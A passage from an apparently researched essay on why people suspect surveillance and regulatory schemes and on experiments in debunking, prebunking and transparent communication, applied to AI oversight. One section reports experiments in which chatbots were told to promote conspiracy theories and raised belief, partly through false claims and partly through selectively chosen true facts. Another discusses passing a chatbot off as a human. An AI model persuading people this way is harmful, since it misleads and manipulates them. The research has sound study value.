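The consumers' association then paid for a legal study. In *Het wetsvoorstel ‘slimme meters’*, Cuijpers and Koops (2008) tested the scheme against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home. Under Article 8, a government may interfere with privacy only if it does so lawfully, for an accepted aim, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". Cuijpers and Koops concluded that the scheme failed the necessity test. The government had not shown why detailed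 readings had to leave the house, since a display on the wall might persuade a family to save energy at least as well as a supplier's website. It had also given too little evidence of energy fraud to justify putting a remote switch in every home.

In April 2009 the Senate refused to accept the bills as they stood. It has no power to amend legislation, so it made the minister bring in further bills that changed the first two. Under the law that parliament finally approved in February 2011, a household could:

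1. keep its old meter;
2. have a smart meter but tell the operator not to read it remotely;
3. accept a standard set of readings, taken every two months, for the annual bill, and when the customer moves or changes supplier;
4. agree to more detailed readings, and withdraw that consent at any time.

On the standard setting, routine readings fell from tens of thousands a year to about a dozen. Operators could take additional readings to keep the network running.

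Privacy may not have decided the matter. Cuijpers and Koops are describing the influence of their own study, and the senators had other reasons to hesitate. A document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, mentions new cost-benefit analyses alongside the legal study, and adds that the minister herself no longer considered the expected 2% energy saving firm. Senators who doubt that a scheme will save much energy have less reason to accept its intrusions. The threat of prison also did the scheme a lot of damage. The minister promised to deal with refusals "in a practical way", but would not rule out prosecutions.

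Under the voluntary scheme, nearly 3 million households had a smart meter by the end of 2016, and more than four in five had one by the early 2020s. In *Privacy checklist for smart meters helps consumers make more conscious choices*, the Dutch consumer regulator ACM judged that the introduction was going well and listed questions for people to ask before sharing their data with energy-saving services.

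The government got most of the meters it wanted without forcing anyone. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a right to refuse doesn't have to ruin a scheme, although many people probably accepted because saying yes to an installer is easier than saying no. Cuijpers and Koops had worried that the choice might not last, because European law set a target of 80% coverage wherever the benefits outweighed the costs. If many more households had refused, the government would have had a reason to press them.

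### Oxford's traffic filters

Oxfordshire County Council first proposed traffic filters in 2015 and approved a trial on 29 November 2022. A filter is a point on a road where cameras read number plates during certain hours, and the council fines car drivers £70 if they pass without a permit. According to the council's *Oxford traffic filters*, vans, lorries and motorbikes need no permit. Residents of the city and some nearby areas can drive through on 100 days a year, and other residents of the county on 25. Drivers can still reach every address at any time, but some have to take the ring road.

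The day after the vote, a website called Vision News announced that the council had passed a "climate lockdown" (PolitiFact lists the article among its sources). Other sites wrote that the council would track people and confine them to their districts. A Sky News Australia presenter and the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson passed the story on, according to the European Newsroom. Careless reporting also helped the story spread. Duncan Enright, the county councillor responsible for transport, had told *The Times* that the plan was "definitely going ahead". Pallavi Sethi, who checked the claim for Logically Facts, found that the *Oxford Mail* had misreported him as insisting that the plan would go ahead "whether people liked it or not". Conspiracy websites then repeated the phrase.

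The story combined the policies of two councils. The county council, which runs the roads, wanted the traffic filters. The city council was writing a planning document that endorsed the 15-minute neighbourhood, the idea that people should have shops, parks and a doctor within a short walk of home. Anyone who combined the two policies could imagine a city divided into closed districts, with cameras enforcing the boundaries.

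On 7 December the two councils published a joint question-and-answer rebuttal, which was right on the main points (Oxfordshire County Council, 2022). The filters were not barriers, nobody would be confined, and the scheme was not secret, since it had gone through public consultations in 2019 and 2022. The councils also corrected a popular claim that 93% of people had opposed the filters in the latest consultation. The survey company had classed 7% of the written comments about the scheme's benefits as supportive and 8% as opposed, while most comments were about something else.

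Some of the councils' answers were oversimplified. They replied "No" when asked whether residents would need permission to travel across the city, although a driver would need a permit to take the direct route. They called the 93% figure a "deliberate misrepresentation" without showing that the error was intentional. They also treated the filters and the 15-minute idea as entirely separate, but Full Fact's *No evidence councils are planning to restrict when residents can go* (2023) points out that the county's travel plan, which includes the filters, also promotes "20-minute neighbourhoods". A suspicious resident who found that phrase would have had a reason to stop believing the rest of the rebuttal, even though the phrase isn't evidence of a lockdown.

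The claim led to threats against councillors and staff by email, telephone and social media, and the councils reported the worst to the police, according to BBC's *Oxfordshire and Oxford councillors threatened over traffic filters*. Cherwell's *Oxford Councillors receive death threats* (2023) reports that Enright received death threats that left him feeling "bruised" and "cautious". In February 2023, about 2,000 people joined protests in the city. That month, Conservative MP Nick Fletcher asked for a debate on the "international socialist concept" of 15-minute cities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Business of the House Debate* (2023).

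In October ministers took up parts of the claim. Mark Harper, the transport secretary, told the Conservative conference that it was "sinister" for councils to "decide how often you go to the shops" and to ration road use with cameras. The Independent's *Transport secretary Mark Harper attacks Oxford traffic plans* reports that he named Oxfordshire's permits when an interviewer asked which council he meant. He was right that the council would ration road use, because the permits would limit driving on those six roads to 100 days a year. But his remark about shops was false, because a driver could visit the same shop every day by another route. Full Fact asked him for a correction and got no reply.

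Harper had more power than the websites. The UK government's *The plan for drivers* (2023) promised to stop councils from using 15-minute cities to "police people's lives", and gave Oxford as its example. One option was to cut off councils' access to the national vehicle records that they use to fine drivers. Ministers who believed the lockdown story could have asked the council for its plans. Instead, they repeated part of the story, which gave people a respectable reason to believe all of it. The Conservatives lost power in 2024, and the following year a Labour minister told parliament that the government had "no plans" to pursue the idea (Greenwood, 2025, *Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency*).

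The city council also tried changing its vocabulary, removing "15-minute cities" from its draft plan in March 2024 because the phrase had become too toxic. *‘Toxic’ 15-minute city phrase cut from Oxford local plan* (Ames, 2024) quotes Louise Upton, the councillor in charge of planning, as saying this would make "no noticeable difference to our planning decisions". Her statement was honest, but it also showed opponents that the council was keeping the policy and hiding the name. Like the renaming of the AI safety institutes, the change did not end the accusation. In January 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that the government had approved "Stalinist" 15-minute cities, and Fletcher shared the article on Facebook with a comment that ended "Now it's policy."

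Sethi (2026) rebutted that article in a commentary for the London School of Economics, noting, for instance, that it had confused the six filters with six neighbourhoods. But she went too far in writing that no traffic scheme "impedes public freedom". A fine for driving down a public road does limit freedom, as speed limits do, and the council has to show that faster buses and less congestion justify the limit.

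The trial began on 28 September 2026, after long delays caused by work at the railway station. For most of the previous year, drivers without a permit could pay the county a temporary £5 charge to go through the same six places. Oxfordshire County Council's *Traffic filter trial to start on 14 September* (2026) explained in July, before the start date slipped by two weeks, that drivers would no longer have that option. During the first six months, a driver's first offence brings a warning instead of a fine.

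The first results are mildly encouraging. Oxfordshire County Council's *Park and ride use and city centre footfall rise in first month* reports that bus journeys took 35% less time on St Clement's Street and 14% less on Abingdon Road, and that the centre had 3.6% more visitors than a year before. The council compared one month's bus times with an average from winter 2022–23, so other changes since then may explain part of the difference. It also withheld its data on general traffic times because of inconsistencies, and it acknowledges hearing concerns about congestion on Botley Road.

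People can now check the original prediction against the trial, which has been running for more than two months. Anyone with a car can still drive from one side of Oxford to the other. People who feared the restrictions would gradually tighten may point to the loss of the £5 option, although the county had always described that charge as temporary.

Meanwhile, the local argument has become an ordinary one about who should have to drive the longer route. On 23 November the city council voted 26 to 21 to ask for passes valid 365 days a year for every city resident, according to Oxford Clarion's *The Clarion, 24 November 2026* (2026). The vote was symbolic because the decision belongs to the county council. The county will decide at a public meeting before the trial order expires, according to Oxfordshire County Council's *Traffic Filters Trial*.

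### Changes that a sceptic can check

| Scheme | What the authority changed | What prompted the change | Use afterwards | Other likely influences on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British app | Moved the matching of contacts from a server to phones | Mostly Apple's limits on Bluetooth | About 21 million downloads in the first months | Fear of the virus, publicity |
| Norwegian app | Deleted the data, then stopped recording location | The data protection authority | Had to start again with a new app | A worse outbreak by then |
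| TraceTogether | Limited police use by law | Public anger at the disclosure | Rose from 78% to over 90% | Needed to enter many buildings |
| Dutch meters | Took far fewer readings and let people refuse | The Senate | Over four in five households | Free, and easier to accept than refuse |
| Oxford filters | Dropped a phrase from the city's plan | Abuse and protests | Drivers must comply or pay | Compulsory |

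How much people used a scheme after it changed is weak evidence that the change won them over, because in every case something else also raised or lowered its use.

Trust in government is a rival explanation, but it doesn't account for the whole pattern. Singaporeans trust their government more than people in most countries do, which may be why so few left TraceTogether after ministers broke a promise. The Dutch are also fairly trusting by European standards, yet their Senate rejected a compulsory smart meter. Trust in government is much lower in Britain, but millions installed a voluntary app from the health service. They may have trusted the health service more than ministers, or felt they had little to lose.

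The size of the burden seems to matter at least as much. A smart meter requires no effort from the household once it is installed. The British app placed little burden on its users until they received an alert to stay at home. In July 2021 it was sending nearly 700,000 alerts a week, and many people switched it off or deleted it, although its handling of their data had not changed. Officials responded by reducing how far back the app looked for contacts of infected people without symptoms, from five days to two. Oxford's filters inconvenience some drivers every day, which helps to explain why they attracted more anger than a meter that could reveal far more about people's private lives.

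A change works best when it addresses the specific complaint. If Oxfordshire deleted every law-abiding driver's number plate within a second, that would address the fear of tracking but wouldn't help a nurse with a longer drive to work. The permits helped her more, and the county added them after listening to residents, months before anyone wrote about a lockdown.

The changes also differ in how much trust they require. A household told that its meter will send fewer readings has to believe the operator or find an engineer who can check. A law against misuse protects people only as well as courts and officials enforce it. The right to refuse a meter requires much less trust, because a Dutch family could test it by turning the installer away and seeing whether it was fined.

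Some schemes can't offer that right. A traffic filter wouldn't work if drivers were free to ignore it, and smugglers would opt out of chip tracking. Authorities that can't let people refuse have to rely on the other two changes, and should make them before they are accused of controlling people. If Singapore had passed its law in March 2020, ministers would have known what they could truthfully promise in June.

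## Experiments on answering conspiracy claims and earning trust

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message by randomly assigning people to see it or not, which should leave the two groups otherwise alike. Cases such as Singapore's contact-tracing app and the Dutch smart meter can't show how far a concession by itself wins people over, but experiments are somewhat less realistic. Most participants in the experiments below were volunteers who read a text or typed to a chatbot for a few minutes, and most answered questions about it straight afterwards.

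### Debunking with a chatbot

Debunking, or correcting a false claim after people have encountered it, seemed until recently to do little to reduce conspiracy beliefs. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants. Counterarguments had small effects at best, whether they relied on facts, empathy or ridicule. The most successful reduced belief by 0.37 standard deviations, so the average person who read it would be less convinced of the conspiracy theory than about 64% of people who hadn't.

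Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that these arguments had been too general. Two people who think the US government arranged the attacks of 11 September 2001 may rely on quite different evidence, and a standard leaflet may not address either person's evidence. So they asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They gave the answers to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and instructed it to change the participant's mind. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the same model about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

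Across two experiments with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, belief fell by about a fifth. The fall was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points larger in the second. The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant recovery in belief. Even if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. Belief fell less, by 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. These results count against the idea that people hold such beliefs mainly to satisfy psychological needs, because facts do not satisfy those needs.

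Most participants remained believers, though. In the first experiment, 27% of those who argued with the chatbot ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The participants were Americans who had signed up for paid surveys and were willing to have the conversation, which committed activists might refuse. The chatbot was also patient and attentive, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of its evidence from that of its manner.

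### Whether people mind that it is an AI

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether the result depended on people knowing that they were talking to a machine. About half of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory, and the rest described some other belief that experts reject. All of them argued with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". The label made no significant difference. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or 12%, measured immediately after the chat. In the "expert" group, 21% wrote that they suspected an AI, but leaving them out did not change the result.

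A later experiment by Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the opposite. They recruited 554 British and American people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Some knew they were debating an AI. The others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to keep up the pretence. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and by 13.8 points with the human one. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which seemed to account for part of the difference.

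Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI when their own health is at stake, or that the public may have become warier of chatbots by the time of their study. They excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so the participants who remained in that group may have been more trusting.

The difference matters for AI oversight because the people an authority most wants to reach may distrust the companies that make the chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, come closest to testing this. They had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest warning came with a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman beside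 a leading politician from the opposing party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale of 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning removed 28% of the effect. People who had read this warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued harder with it.

In the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, people with little trust in AI or in institutions also changed their minds, but less than others did. So a chatbot could probably persuade some people who distrust AI companies that, say, the Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch. I expect the effect would be smaller than any of these figures, because the subject is harder. None of these researchers set out to test a chatbot on rules that would bind the company that built it, and Boissin herself cautioned that her result did not mean that "source effects never matter"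 (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

People would also have good reason to discount such a chatbot. If Anthropic's Claude explained why Anthropic's preferred bill was harmless, it would have the same kind of conflict of interest as WHO's advisers on antivirals. It would be fairer to use models from several competing companies, publish their instructions, and have them quote the disputed clause so that readers could look it up.

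If Ballot and colleagues are right, presenting the chatbot as a person might well work better. But a government that did this would be secretly deceiving the public about AI, and a conspiracy theory that accused it of doing so would be correct.

### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether a chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory can also talk them into one. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told the model to refute or promote it.

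Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed promoted the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The ordinary version was about as persuasive in both directions. When told to use only accurate arguments, it still refuted theories nearly as well, but its ability to promote them fell by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead.

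| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its checked claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly disobeyed and argued against the theory, which suggests that developers can build in some protection if they choose to. They have since released newer models, so the ranking of companies is probably out of date. The more lasting finding is that a model can mislead people with few false claims. Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini and shifted people's beliefs at least as much. Even when nearly everything GPT-4o said was accurate, it still raised belief a little by choosing suggestive facts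 and leaving out their context. The argument that AI evaluators are preparing to censor chatbots similarly starts with well-documented links between people and ends with a conjecture.

Participants in the first experiment also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the refuting chatbot's, and the promoting chatbot raised their trust in AI more. Some of this is unsurprising, since they had chosen theories they already found half plausible.

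The damage was reversible, at least in the short term. When the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them and had it correct its false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Outside an experiment, someone who secretly uses a chatbot to spread a rumour is unlikely to admit it and correct the false claims soon afterwards.

People were also much less willing to share posts supporting the theory after talking to a chatbot that argued against it. Chatbots that promoted the theory made people more willing to share such posts, but the change was much smaller. The posts were mock-ups that nobody published, but if people behave the same way online, false claims about AI rules may spread less easily than the changes in private belief would suggest.

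### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it. Its advocates often compare it to vaccination. One of the best-known prebunking experiments was about vaccines.

Jolley and Douglas (2017), in *Prevention is better than cure*, gave Americans a text alleging that companies and governments hide the harm vaccines do, a rebuttal, or both in either order. Participants then imagined having a baby daughter and said whether they would vaccinate her against a made-up disease. Those who read the rebuttal first were more willing to vaccinate than those who read only the conspiracy text. Those who read the rebuttal afterwards were not significantly more willing. The result was the same in both experiments, which had 260 and 175 participants.

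This is weaker evidence for "before, not after" than the title implies. Each group had only 50 to 65 people, so Jolley and Douglas could easily have missed a modest benefit from the later rebuttal. They also compared each order with the conspiracy text alone rather than with the other order. One of those comparisons can be statistically significant and the other not, even if the two orders don't reliably differ. The chatbot experiments have since shown that correction can work after people have believed something for years, provided that it addresses their own reasons for believing it.

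The review by O'Mahony and colleagues nevertheless ranked prebunking among the most effective methods. The largest effect, 1.3 standard deviations, was among people who read a factual rebuttal before watching a film that blames the US government for the 2001 attacks. But the rebuttal was much less effective when researchers first warned people that someone was about to try to influence them. An opponent of AI regulation could truthfully give the same warning about a government campaign.

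The review covers few research teams, and its search ended in June 2021. Its table also appears to swap the significance levels for the two orders in Jolley and Douglas's second experiment, so I wouldn't rely on any single figure in it. The only large effect that didn't depend on reaching people before the conspiracy claims did came from a three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience, and few regulators could ask the public for that much time.

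Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran much larger trials, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, using five short videos they had made. Each video explained a manipulation technique, such as scapegoating or the false choice, without mentioning any current controversy. In six online experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at spotting the techniques. The team then ran videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked 22,632 users a single question within about a day. Those who had seen a video were about five percentage points more likely to recognise the technique. That is a useful gain for a cheap advertisement, but recognising scapegoating in a test question doesn't show that viewers would reject a rumour their friends believe. One of the researchers also worked for Google, which owns YouTube.

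The most serious criticism is that such training may make people doubt everything. Suppose people rate true headlines 70 out of 100 for reliability on average, and false ones 50. If training lowers these ratings to 60 and 40, people believe fewer falsehoods but are no better at telling true from false. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham found roughly this pattern in 2023 when they reanalysed experiments with games that teach players to recognise fake news. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones.

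Despite this criticism, there is some evidence that prebunking helps. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting fire with fire*, cite a pooled estimate that it improves people's ability to tell reliable information from misinformation by 0.20 standard deviations. At that effect size, about 58% of trained people would do better than the average untrained person, compared with 50% if the training had no effect.

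Biddlestone and colleagues tried to use people's suspicion to weaken their belief in conspiracy theories. They told people that the real conspiracy was the deliberate spread of these theories, a claim well supported by evidence in the cases they chose. They tested this on COVID-19 vaccines with 720 people and on climate change with 1,077. In both studies, people came to believe more in the conspiracy to spread the theories, but no less in the theories themselves.

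That result is discouraging for supporters of AI oversight, because some of them answer the charge of a secret doomer network by alleging a secret industry campaign. If the result carries over to this debate, their audience will end up believing in both conspiracies.

### Admitting drawbacks and doubts

Authorities often fear that frankness will put people off. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, found that this fear is justified but that reassurance does no better. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, the experiments involved more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Some read a frank description of a vaccine, either favourable or unfavourable, and others read a vague, reassuring one.

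Frank statements about drawbacks made people less willing to have the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An authority that plays down bad news may therefore lose trust without gaining compliance. However, the experiments measured reactions soon after reading, and the argument for openness is mostly about what happens months later, when people find out about the bad news.

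*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive official texts with balanced versions that set out benefits and harms, stated how good the evidence was, and corrected likely misunderstandings. In the first of two British experiments, on COVID-19 vaccines, people trusted both versions about equally (5.28 and 5.39 on a scale of 1 to 7) and were equally willing to be vaccinated. But those who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more and felt less angry reading it. Only the keenest supporters, about one in seven participants, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy, so officials who test a text only on supporters could choose the version that doubters trust less.

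Petersen and colleagues found a loss of willingness to get vaccinated, but Kerr and colleagues did not, most likely because a balanced account of a good vaccine is still mostly favorable. For a measure with heavier drawbacks, such as a pause on AI development, being frank about them would probably reduce support somewhat.

The way an authority states its doubts also affects public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a figure with a numerical range around it, and others saw a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. Both groups noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only a little, and mostly after the verbal warning. This suggests that an AI evaluator who had grounds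 to estimate a 3% chance of an accident, with a range of 1% to 8%, would lose less trust by giving those numbers than by writing that considerable uncertainty remained.

*Key topics in pandemic health risk communication* cites a review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, who found that reports of scientists contradicting one another tended to lower trust, whereas technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, usually did not. Experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so an honest regulator would have to say so, even if that lowers trust.

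Admitting uncertainty early can limit the loss of trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines. People read a message that presented the vaccines' effectiveness as either certain or uncertain, then learned that the vaccines worked less well than stated. Trust in the government's representative fell in both groups, but less among those who had been told of the uncertainty from the start. This is the closest thing to an experimental test of the British government's mistake over beef.

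### Having a say, and knowing who pays

People often accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

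Benjamin Olken found something similar on a larger scale. He randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose a public project, such as a road or a well, either at the usual meeting of representatives or by a direct vote. The direct vote made villagers much more satisfied and more willing to contribute, but had much less effect on which projects were chosen. This is better evidence than a laboratory study because the projects were real and the villagers had to live with them.

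Trying to treat people fairly can also backfire. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues gave police officers a script for roadside breath tests that had them explain the test, ask for the driver's views and thank the driver. These drivers thought better of the police than drivers given ordinary tests. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers' satisfaction fell relative to areas that had kept their usual practice. The researchers attributed much of this to how managers had introduced the scheme to officers. A consultation on AI rules could fail in the same way if the officials running it thought it was a waste of time.

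Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people's judgments less accurate. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the increase, so their guesses were further from the truth than when the conflict was secret. Advisers may have felt that disclosure gave them licence to exaggerate, or that they needed to exaggerate to offset the expected discount.

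Sunita Sah and colleagues later found that disclosure can lower trust in an adviser while making people more likely to follow the advice, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. This pressure to comply eased when people could decide in private.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also lower trust in work that deserves it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company, rather than the government's National Institutes of Health, had funded its trial. They discounted rigorous company-funded trials as well as poor ones. METR runs this risk when it discloses its ties to AI companies, because readers learn that a conflict exists but not how much it affected the findings.

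These experiments compare disclosing a conflict of interest with keeping it secret for good, but in public life such conflicts often come out anyway, as WHO learned. An authority can therefore usually choose only whether people hear about the conflict from the authority or from somebody else. The swine flu affair had already suggested keeping people with a stake in the outcome away from the decision, and the coin-jar result strengthens that case.

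### Messages about AI, and RAND's counter-story

In experiments on messages about AI itself, Hoes and Gilardi measured worries and Lundgren and Tallberg measured policy preferences. But DiGiuseppe and Robison measured trust, and found that their strongest warning about ChatGPT's bias lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and support for politicians using AI to research policy by 0.24. These changes are small, but they came from a single short message, and in ordinary life people see such messages repeatedly.

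RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) proposes a much broader message, an "overarching counternarrative" to be put in place before conspiracy theories about AI take hold. In this commentary, Douglas Yeung, a behavioural scientist at RAND, argues that AI lends itself to such theories because its workings are obscure and powerful companies control it. The counternarrative might present AI as a technology that will spread to everyone, as personal computers did, and algorithms as "a mere reflection of ourselves". Yeung says it should also stress scientific and public agreement, and come with campaigns explaining how particular systems work, what data they collect and for whom.

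Yeung doesn't test the idea, and the experiments support only parts of it. Communicating early is sensible, and so is explaining what a particular system collects, which answers the kind of question suspicious people ask. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the vaccines, about a third said that official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of these complained that they couldn't understand it, and many that it left out key information. People are not always good judges of why they changed their minds, but these complaints fit what Petersen and colleagues found.

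The reassuring story is the weak part because it resembles the vague messages that lowered trust in those experiments, and some of it is misleading. A few companies do control the most capable models, and Google's engineers, not the public, decided how Gemini would draw America's founders. Scientists also don't agree about the danger, so a campaign could not honestly stress a consensus. Anyone who had accepted the story in 2023 would have had reason to feel deceived in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

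Institutes such as RAND and METR would also be awkward messengers, because the Foundation for Freedom Online already cites the links between them as evidence of a hidden network. If such institutes ran a coordinated campaign to calm the public, the foundation would have a stronger example to cite than any it has now. The campaign could also weaken support for oversight, since people who no longer worry about AI have less reason to want it inspected.

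### Persuading people and deserving their trust

Lowering belief in a false plot is a different aim from deserving trust, and several of these experiments achieved one without the other. In the second experiment by Kerr and colleagues, the persuasive text about a nuclear power station won more support for nuclear power than the balanced one, although readers found it less trustworthy. Lind's students felt better about a decision their opinions could not affect. Ballot and colleagues got their best results by lying about who was talking. A government could use all three techniques without becoming more honest or less dangerous.

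If Singapore had used a chatbot in June 2020 to reassure people who suspected that the police could get their contact-tracing data, the chatbot would probably have quoted the minister's promise. It might have been very persuasive, even though the suspicion was correct. Telling the model to be accurate might not have helped, because a correct answer depended on something the minister had missed.

A method that reduces belief in true suspicions as well as it does in false ones is manipulation, whatever its user intends. Researchers can test for this by trying it on both. In the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of drug experiments on people. Their belief rose by 6.5 points on average, and the difference from the other participants was statistically significant. That is encouraging, but 1.2%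 is only about 26 people, and the margin of error around their average ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. These were also famous cases that a model's training data would cover, so a suspicion that is true but not yet proved would be a much harder test.

Average accuracy can't show whether a message helps people tell true conspiracy theories from false ones, because most of the theories in these studies are false. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, an automated fact-check classed 91% of them as false and 2% as true. A message that simply made people doubt every accusation would improve their accuracy about nine times in ten, but it would also lead them to reject true claims, such as that the CIA owned Crypto AG.

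A fair test for AI oversight could mix accusations known to be true with others known to be false. The true ones could be that SB 1047 originally threatened developers with a perjury charge and that an American lawmaker proposed limits on whether an exported chip would start. The false ones could be that SB 1047 would have jailed developers for failing to foresee misuse and that the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch. An honest explanation should raise belief in the first two and lower it in the others. An explanation that lowered belief in all four would be effective propaganda, even if every sentence in it was accurate.
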